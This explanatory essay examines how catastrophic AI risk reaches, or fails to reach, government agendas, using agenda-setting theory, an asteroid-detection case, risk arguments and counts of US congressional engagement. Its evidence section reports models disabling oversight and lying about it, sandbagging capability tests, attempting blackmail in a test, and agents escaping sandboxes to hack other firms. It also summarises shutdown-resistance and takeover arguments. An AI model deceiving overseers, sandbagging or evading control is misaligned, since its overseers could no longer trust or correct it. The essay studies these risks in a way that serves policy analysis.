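# Why policymakers have engaged little with arguments about catastrophic AI risk

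## How an issue reaches a government's agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. It includes existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Those who warn of such harm describe two main ways it could happen. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do damage, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or developing weapons. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Many of the warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human ability across nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it.

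In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the years that followed, most legislators and officials said little about the idea, and legislated on it even less. Attention in Washington rose in 2026. Some members of the administration floated strict licensing of AI models before release, Lawfare reported, and attention rose more sharply in September, but legislation did not keep pace. Any claim that policymakers engage little with catastrophic AI risk should therefore specify the period it covers and what counts as engagement.

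A policymaker here is an elected legislator, a minister or executive official, or a member of their senior staff. Engagement is observable attention to an argument, and it rises in steps from a public mention to a question at a hearing, a sponsored bill, and an enacted rule. A senator can mention an argument in one sentence, but a bill takes months of staff time and gives opponents something to attack, and a law needs a majority. Someone who counts mentions will therefore find far more engagement than someone who counts laws, and the two can disagree about how much policymakers have engaged even when they agree on the facts.

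There is some evidence that officials can take up a concern about AI without proposing anything specific to address it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Ethical concerns about AI appeared throughout them, which Schiff thought might be unprecedented for a new technology. But the officials who wrote the documents often failed to turn those concerns into specific proposals, and the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic growth and rivalry between states. Schiff studied issues such as privacy and fairness, so the result applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

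### Three streams and a window

A government's agenda is the short list of problems to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process by which problems get onto that list. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), research on agenda-setting began as a challenge to models in which policy moves rationally through fixed stages such as intelligence gathering, application and appraisal. John Kingdon set out the best-known alternative in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US government. He described three largely independent streams of activity.

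In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, though many bad conditions never get this far. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) applies Kingdon's scheme to AI risk and gives the basic requirements: the public must find the condition intolerable, the government must be able to do something about it, and it must seem to be the government's responsibility. Statistics help, and so does framing, the choice of which aspect of an issue to present as the problem. The paper's example is transport for disabled people. A city can buy some special vans if this is framed as a transport problem, but may have to refit its buses and subways if it is framed as a civil rights problem.

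The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups circulate for years, mostly out of public view. The specialists discard those that look unworkable, unaffordable or contrary to the values of the people who would have to vote for them. The political stream consists of the national mood, interest group activity, and who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Some windows open on schedule, with an election or a budget deadline, and others open because something has gone wrong. Even then, somebody has to connect the three. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They present their proposal as a solution to a problem that already has attention, and take it to politicians who are ready to act.

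Since policy windows close quickly, proposals that already exist have a large advantage. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives the example of the SolarWinds hack, a breach of US government networks that became public in 2020. Nine months earlier, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an advisory body on cyber defence, had published more than 80 recommendations. Congress drew heavily on them for its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents.

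Kingdon's scheme explains successes better than it predicts them, because an analyst can describe almost any law, once it has passed, as a meeting of the three streams. It is more useful for diagnosing failure. When an issue has stayed off the agenda, an analyst can ask whether officials did not see a problem, had no usable proposal, or saw no political reason to act, each of which calls for a different remedy.

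### Long quiet, sudden change and fading interest

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why policy on a subject can barely change for decades and then change greatly within a few years. They argue that Congress and the president can deal with only a few matters at once, so they leave most subjects to small groups of committee members, agency officials and interested industries, who share a favourable picture of their subject and adjust policy in small steps. Policy changes quickly when critics spread a different picture and take the dispute to a place these insiders do not control, such as a court, a rival committee or a state government, where each new participant draws in others. Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s American officials and journalists mostly treated it as clean progress. Two decades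 later they were arguing about accidents and waste, and its promoters had lost their hold on the committees and agencies that used to protect it.

On this account, one would see years of silence whether an issue will never move up the agenda or is about to do so quickly, so one can't infer much from the silence alone.

The change often begins with a focusing event, a sudden, widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the standard study, includes both events that do harm and events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, provided that officials and the public learn of them at nearly the same moment. Some of these events have had large effects. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a general law about oil spills, but it passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Other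 events did much less, and much depends on whether a group already has a remedy to propose. After earthquakes, witnesses in Congress talked about research and building standards, because engineers and seismologists had organised themselves and had proposals to promote. After hurricanes, which had no comparable lobby, the discussion was mostly about relief money.

Attention to an issue also fades. In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only specialists know about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. People gradually realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Interest declines, and finally the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time. Downs did not test the cycle systematically, and he expected concern about the environment to fade more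 slowly than concern about most other problems. He also observed that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the alarm tend to outlast it, so a short period of attention can matter if it leads to a lasting institution.

Congress's treatment of AI resembles the downward part of the cycle. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a free-market think tank wary of AI regulation, contrasts two Senate hearings about two years apart. At the first, in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed new federal regulators, licences and compulsory audits. By mid-2025, members were giving somewhat more weight to AI's benefits, and a major fight was over what to do about state regulation. Downs's stages need not happen only once or in order, as the surge of 2026 shows.

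### A worked case: the search for dangerous asteroids

The US government's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth illustrates how the three streams apply to a catastrophic risk. It began in the House science committee, under the California Democrat George Brown. In 1991 the committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so prudence required some preparation. It directed NASA to run two studies, one on finding such objects much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999) reprints the committee's words.

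The first study produced a concrete plan, published in January 1992 as *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison 1992). NASA's workshop proposed six telescopes with mirrors about 2.5 metres across. They would have cost around $50 million to build and $10 to $15 million a year to run, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. At the rate of discovery at the time, a nearly complete census of the large asteroids would have taken several centuries. *The Spaceguard Survey* estimated that the network would cut that to about 25 years.

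Nobody built the network as planned. The proposal addressed a defined problem and had been costed, but it had hardly any political support. At a hearing in March 1993 Brown conceded that members new to the subject tended to be sceptical, since none of their "friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid". David Morrison, the NASA scientist who presented the plan that day, later recalled very little recognition or support outside the committee.

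In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. The collision harmed nobody, but television coverage showed the public that large impacts still happen. Brown's committee then pressed NASA for a programme to find, within ten years, the asteroids and comets more than 1 km across whose orbits cross the Earth's. The next month NASA appointed a committee under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to draw up the plan and its budget. Landis and colleagues credit the comet with "significant impetus", which seems right, although Congress had asked its first question three years earlier. The collision sped up existing work because people were already in place to make use of it.

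The goal took its lasting form in 1998. Landis and colleagues describe it as a directive from Congress, but the record of that year's House hearing suggests it was more of a promise that members pressed NASA to make. According to *Asteroids*, a NASA memorandum on the hearing, the Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, scolded NASA for not spending what the Shoemaker committee had recommended. NASA's witness, Carl Pilcher, replied that the agency was committed to cataloguing 90% of the objects larger than 1 km within a decade and had doubled the budget, to $3 million a year. Ralph Hall of Texas asked whether it took a calamity before anyone would take something seriously, and he and Rohrabacher told each witness to write a two-page action plan. NASA saved money by refitting old, little-used telescopes. It reached 90% at the end of 2010, about two years late.

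Asteroid impacts were easier to get onto the government's agenda than most hazards, partly because astronomers could measure both the risk and their progress in reducing it. At the 1998 hearing, one congressman read from a witness's chart that an American's chance of dying in an asteroid impact was 1 in 20,000, the same as in a plane crash. *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Morrison 2002) gave a similar figure for large asteroids, about 1 in a million per person per year, or roughly 1 in 14,000 over a 70-year lifetime. Astronomers also estimated that there were between 900 and 1,300 large asteroids, and they could count how many they had found. In 2002 Morrison told the committee that the survey had already cut the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact by more than half.

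The second is that the proposal was cheap and specific, and threatened no one's business. Perry and Uuk borrow a distinction from the political scientist Theodore Lowi between distributive policies, which spend general tax money on a particular project, and regulatory policies, which restrict what people or firms may do. The asteroid survey is distributive, whereas AI safety standards are regulatory, and Perry and Uuk expect the fight over them to involve regulators, experts and business. The asteroid case shows that a catastrophic risk can reach a government's agenda without a disaster on Earth, but it is weak evidence that the same can happen when the remedy would constrain a powerful industry.

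The move from the agenda to a statute took seven more years. Washington was mainly talking about Saddam Hussein when Rohrabacher opened another hearing in October 2002. He felt obliged to compare asteroids with Hussein, and argued that the government should attend to long-term threats as well as short-term ones. The hearing charter in House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003) recounts that in March 2002 astronomers had noticed an asteroid only four days after it passed the Earth at about the distance of the Moon. NASA's witness nevertheless called it premature to extend the search to smaller objects.

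Rohrabacher introduced a bill to do so in 2004, but it did not become law. He tried again in March 2005, and in May the committee approved the new bill by voice vote. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) describes the bill at that stage, which called for a search for all near-Earth objects at least 100 metres across and authorised $20 million for each of two years. Congress enacted a version of it on 30 December 2005 as part of a larger NASA law. That version raised the threshold to 140 metres and set a goal of finding 90% of such objects within 15 years, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

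Congress authorised money for the new goal but did not appropriate new funds, and the administration did not budget for it. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that NASA therefore made little progress in the first five years. The deadline passed in 2020. By April 2025 NASA estimated that it had found about 45% of the objects, and one full-time civil servant was overseeing its planetary defence office, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA is building a $1.6 billion space telescope to finish the search, but it will launch no earlier than September 2027, nearly seven years after the deadline, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026).

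## The published arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of a large asteroid impact, so people who warn of one have to rely on arguments, with some support from experiments. When Congress took up the search for asteroids, by contrast, astronomers could tell it roughly how many large ones there were and how often one hits the Earth. Four arguments about AI dominate the literature. The first is that people might lose control of AI systems, and the second is that people might misuse them. The third is that competition might push companies and governments to deploy systems they know to be unsafe, which would make both loss of control and misuse more likely. The fourth is that people might hand so much work and so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose influence over their own society, even if no system ever resists human control.

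### Loss of control

The oldest argument is about control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to show them how to control it.

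Good did not explain why an ultraintelligent machine might fail to be docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two reasons in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not necessarily become kind as it became more intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, protecting their goals from change, and staying in operation, since a machine can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

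The orthogonality thesis concerns what someone could build, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions noted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014). It leaves open what companies are likely to build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more practical reason for concern in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually design a machine to achieve a fixed objective as well as possible. But people are bad at listing everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

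Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers until it performs well in training, not by writing goals into it, and nobody knows what drives it ends up with. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans went on to invent contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else.

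Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the combined argument in roughly these steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. Whatever goal the system has, it will probably also try to keep running, keep its goal and gain resources.
3. It may improve its own design until it is far more intelligent than people.
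4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it will resist.
5. Because it plans, persuades and finds weaknesses better than they do, it will succeed.

### Carlsmith's calculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe without assuming that a machine will rapidly redesign itself, an idea many readers find hard to accept. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. He gave each premise a probability so that critics could say where they disagreed.

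Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or engineering. They make and carry out plans. And they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. He asked how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

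| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
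| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note doesn't include revised premises.

The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Lowering each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the total to 1.8%, and raising each by ten points increases it to 12%. Two people who differ by 20 points on each of these premises can therefore differ more than sixfold on the conclusion. A ten-point increase also matters more when the starting probability is low. Applied only to the premise about how hard safe systems are to build, it raises the total to 6.4%, compared with 5.8% for the premise about incentives. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the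 rest unchanged gives 9.9%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

He also warned that a long chain of premises can mislead. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so underestimate the later ones. On the other hand, he conceded that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but admitted that he was used to his first set of numbers by then. Researchers give widely varying probabilities in surveys, and some critics think officials cannot use such estimates at all. The calculation is more helpful for locating a disagreement, since anyone who finds 5% absurd should be able to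 say which premise was given too high a probability.

### Evidence from recent models

The current official summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It makes no policy recommendations. It names three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they can do serious harm. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think human extinction is a realistic outcome.

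Several experiments bear on Carlsmith's premise that unsafe systems may be easier to build than safe ones and still look good enough to deploy. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. A developer who relies on tests could easily approve such a model. Another experiment resembles Russell's worry on a small scale. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

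These results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use, since researchers designed many of the tests to provoke it. Evidence from outside such tests came in 2026, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* (2026). These incidents make it more plausible that AI systems will do unintended damage, although $1 trillion in damage is still a very long way off.

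The evidence for the premises about ability has changed fastest. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. But their evidence stops before December 2025, and they reported that the length of task an agent could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so their judgement was bound to become outdated quickly. The behaviour of recent models provides hardly any evidence about the step from serious damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so that premise still rests on reasoning alone.

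### Misuse

According to the misuse argument, some people want to kill very large numbers of others, but few of them have the expertise to make a biological weapon. AI can supply much of that expertise, and the remaining obstacles will not stop everyone. A single successful attack could kill millions. The argument does not assume superintelligence or a machine with goals of its own.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, was an early statement of the general case and dealt mainly with hacking, drones and propaganda. Biology became prominent after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and outlined how someone might obtain them.

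Later models have far more knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. By contrast, only 3% of the 375 specialised biological tools in one survey had any safeguards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited a warning from an international group of experts that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

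The weak point is the assumption that a lack of expertise is what holds attackers back. Some experts argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and controlled materials and to carry out delicate laboratory work. Trials that compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet could settle this, but their results conflict. Earlier trials found little or no benefit from AI, while a more recent one found a substantial benefit. Many of the trials were small, and researchers have to test people on harmless substitutes because the law restricts work on real weapons. It is also unclear whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained people more efficient, which greatly affects the number of potential attackers.

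The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because criminals and groups linked to states already use AI to carry them out. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and up to late 2025 AI had mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger. To kill millions of people, an attacker would have to go further, for example by cutting off power or water to a large population for a long time. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

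### Competitive pressure

A company that tests a system thoroughly and limits what it can do loses time, money or performance. Carlsmith mentions a common name for this loss, the "alignment tax". If the first company to release a powerful system gains a lot, and no company can be sure that its rivals will take the same precautions, each has a reason to take fewer than it would if everyone had to take them. The same reasoning applies to governments that fear falling behind another country. The least cautious competitor then strongly influences how careful the others can be and still compete.

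*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can raise the risk of disaster. So can giving them more information about one another's progress, which counts against the hope that openness between rivals will calm a race.

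There is some evidence that the pressure is real. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading company did so.

Competition does not always favour recklessness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise dropped out after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo grew. Carlsmith, too, expects liability, regulation and public anger to restrain developers, and he notes that societies have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. Such restraint works best when the harm comes soon and people can trace it to one company. It works less well against a small chance of a disaster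 that would affect everybody, because the company that takes the risk would bear only a small part of the harm.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without an attack or a rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and soldiers and so have to take some account of what those people want. Voting and consumer choice also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from this dependence on human labour and thought, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

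AI could end the dependence of firms and governments on people. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, wages shrink and consumers lose their influence over what firms produce. A government that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change also makes the others harder to reverse, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against limits on doing so.

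This could happen even if managers did not want it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business and investment to one that let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but no longer control the economy, and a worse one in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They class the process as an existential catastrophe because it could be global and permanent.

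The argument requires AI to replace human labour almost everywhere, and early evidence on that is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report studies from the United States and Denmark that found no effect on overall employment, while other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they combine gradual human decline with the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted. A financial crash, a war or a political revolt could interrupt the process. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not manage to notice the decline and coordinate to stop it, because the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. That is plausible, but it does not show that voters would accept their own impoverishment for decades.

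### Objections and replies

A common objection to the loss-of-control argument is that people would have many chances to intervene. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, and that a superintelligent system would therefore want to keep people alive, much as people want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build and give people plenty of warning. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period, and many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants.

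Swoboda and colleagues reply by separating chances to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence from chances afterwards. They argue that once it exists, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons facilities and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This part of the reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, and it will not persuade a reader who doubts that such a system is possible, or that intelligence alone can get a chip factory built.

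The paper's point about the earlier stage is harder to dismiss. To stop in time, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then all hold back. New abilities are difficult to predict, and the response to the 2023 letter does not suggest that companies would cooperate. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the institute that published the letter.) Gradual disempowerment raises a further difficulty, because firms could automate the economy one profitable step at a time, with no step that looked like the moment to intervene.

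Swoboda and colleagues also find largely unsupported claims that discussing existential risk distracts from present harms. They then consider an objection they call the argument from human frailty, which holds that AI is dangerous only when people design it carelessly, use it recklessly or regulate it badly. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it does not need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. They reply that some dangers might involve no obvious failing, for example if separate research groups each publish something harmless and the combination is dangerous. A defender could call that a failing too, but then "human frailty" covers every bad outcome and offers no guidance. Someone would still have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

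Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more thorough alternative, in which AI changes the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but by their account it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. They think people can keep control of AI through ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on a system's access, even if the system's goals are imperfect. They also argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. To counter misuse, they prefer to strengthen the target's defences, because a model asked to write an email often lacks the information to detect that the sender is a fraudster.

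Two replies to Narayanan and Kapoor seem important. First, minor jobs are a good test only if a system behaves the same way when the stakes are low as when they are high, and the experiments in which models behaved differently under test cast some doubt on that. Second, the usual limits on the spread of a technology may hardly apply inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work at once. Carlsmith thinks the world would have the least time to correct mistakes if developers increasingly automated AI research. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a serious alternative. They accept that AI will cause accidents and even disasters, but mainly dispute that the remedy is to treat AI as a new kind of adversary.

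The *Noema* essay also compares concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Richards and colleagues mention asteroids as another catastrophe so improbable that society sensibly spends little on it. But the comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Even in 1998, before astronomers had found most of the large asteroids, Congress heard that an American's chance of dying in an impact was only 1 in 20,000. Carlsmith's first estimate of the risk from AI was 1 in 20, which is 1,000 times as high. His estimate is far less solid than one based on counting asteroids and could be badly wrong, but a person who accepts it can conclude that the matter is urgent without assuming infinite harm.

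### What officials would have to accept and do

The misuse argument is the easiest for a government to act on. To do so, officials have to accept that AI gives real help to people who want to cause mass death, and that existing defences may not be enough. Governments already restrict access to dangerous pathogens, control exports of sensitive equipment and prosecute hackers. Bengio and colleagues discuss measures that extend this work: safeguards on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance and using AI to repair software. Some of these measures would be worth taking even if AI added little to the danger.

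Officials have to believe that companies cannot solve the problem of competitive pressure by acting responsibly on their own before they will address it. The natural response is a rule that binds every company, so that none loses business by being careful. Governments routinely make such rules for food and aircraft. Binding rival states is much harder, because each would want proof that the other was complying.

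Gradual disempowerment is harder for officials to address, because they would have to see danger in what looks like economic success. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Those tasks belong to ministries of finance, labour and welfare, few of which would think of them as AI safety.

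The argument that humans could lose control of AI is the hardest for officials to accept, because it depends on a forecast about systems more capable than any they have dealt with, and prominent experts tell them the forecast is wrong. The modest responses are to pay for better tests and to limit what AI systems may do in places such as power grids and banks. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, backed by military force, that bans the development of superintelligence and requires monitoring of large collections of advanced chips. Governments have no past case from which to estimate the danger, and the benefits of a ban would be invisible if it worked. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity would not get a second try, officials would also have to act before any disaster showed that the threat was real.

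## How much policymakers have engaged

At least in the United States, policymakers now engage with catastrophic AI risk much more in what they say than in the laws they pass. By one rough count, about 11 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly expressed concern by January 2026 about AI endangering humanity. In November, another rough count, which used a different standard, found that 162 members of the incoming Congress took catastrophic risk seriously. Congress had still not passed a law requiring AI developers to guard against such risk.

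### Strategy documents, 2016 to 2020

Schiff's study of federal strategy documents provides a historical baseline. Schiff took 66 documents from the government's AI website, dropped a duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI, and read the other 63, about 2,300 pages. They were mostly reports, strategies and requests for information from the executive branch. Schiff marked the problems, solutions and events mentioned in each paragraph, and more than 4,100 paragraphs contained at least one.

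The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had given widely reported warnings about AI, but Schiff found such warnings "hardly present" in the documents. Innovation was the leading theme in 40 of the 63 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The "problem" officials raised most often was how to ensure the country benefited from AI. Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest involving AI.

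The 16 problems on Schiff's coding list include safety, misuse by hostile actors and "value alignment", but not extinction or mass death. One person did all the coding, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have coded the documents the same way. The government also chose which documents to put on the website. Still, someone who read 2,300 pages paragraph by paragraph would probably have noticed if officials had worried about machines escaping human control.

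### Hearings and debates

Congress talked about AI far more after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Legislators in other countries are talking about AI more too. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, from the 2025 edition, found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023.

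These figures cover AI in general, so they can't show whether anyone discussed catastrophic risk. The largest groups of witnesses in Congress spoke about general AI governance (113 between 2017 and 2025) and national security (74), and either group could have said a lot about catastrophic risk or almost nothing. Counting terms such as "superintelligence" and "human extinction" in the Congressional Record, Hansard (the record of the British Parliament) and the debates of the European Parliament would be more informative. Someone would still have to read the passages, because some members may mention extinction only to ridicule the idea.

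How engaged policymakers seemed at a House hearing in June 2025 depends heavily on which passages one reads. The select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing, titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Jack Clark, head of policy at Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group; and the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken. According to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that week, members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

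In the article's excerpts, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent superintelligence that everyone else would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI systems that carry out AI research. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, said, "Anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention."

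The full hearing was less focused. The blogger thezvi went through it member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and found that most of the talk was about beating China. Of the 14 members named there, only four asked about AI that misbehaves, escapes control or does its own research: Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda, Moran and the Republican Neal Dunn. Dunn asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and after Clark tried to reassure him, he said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. The other members mostly asked about topics such as chip smuggling, Chinese competitors and jobs.

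Time was also short. Tokuda asked two other questions before asking about superintelligence, which left no time for an answer. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, proposed an international agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, but his time ran out when Beall had only just turned to superintelligence. Johnson's urgency was partly about China, since he also warned that losing the race could set off a global crisis, and a researcher who read only his most quotable sentence could easily misclassify him.

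By April 2026 the subject was also coming up in discussions not mainly about China. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on AI and American power, the Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". One panellist, Robert Atkinson of a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) also describes questions about sexual deepfakes, chatbots that handle government data, and AI's energy use.

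### Counting members of Congress

Hearings involve only the members who attend, but Zephaniah Roe tried to cover all of Congress in *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. Roe used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the results on three questions: how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

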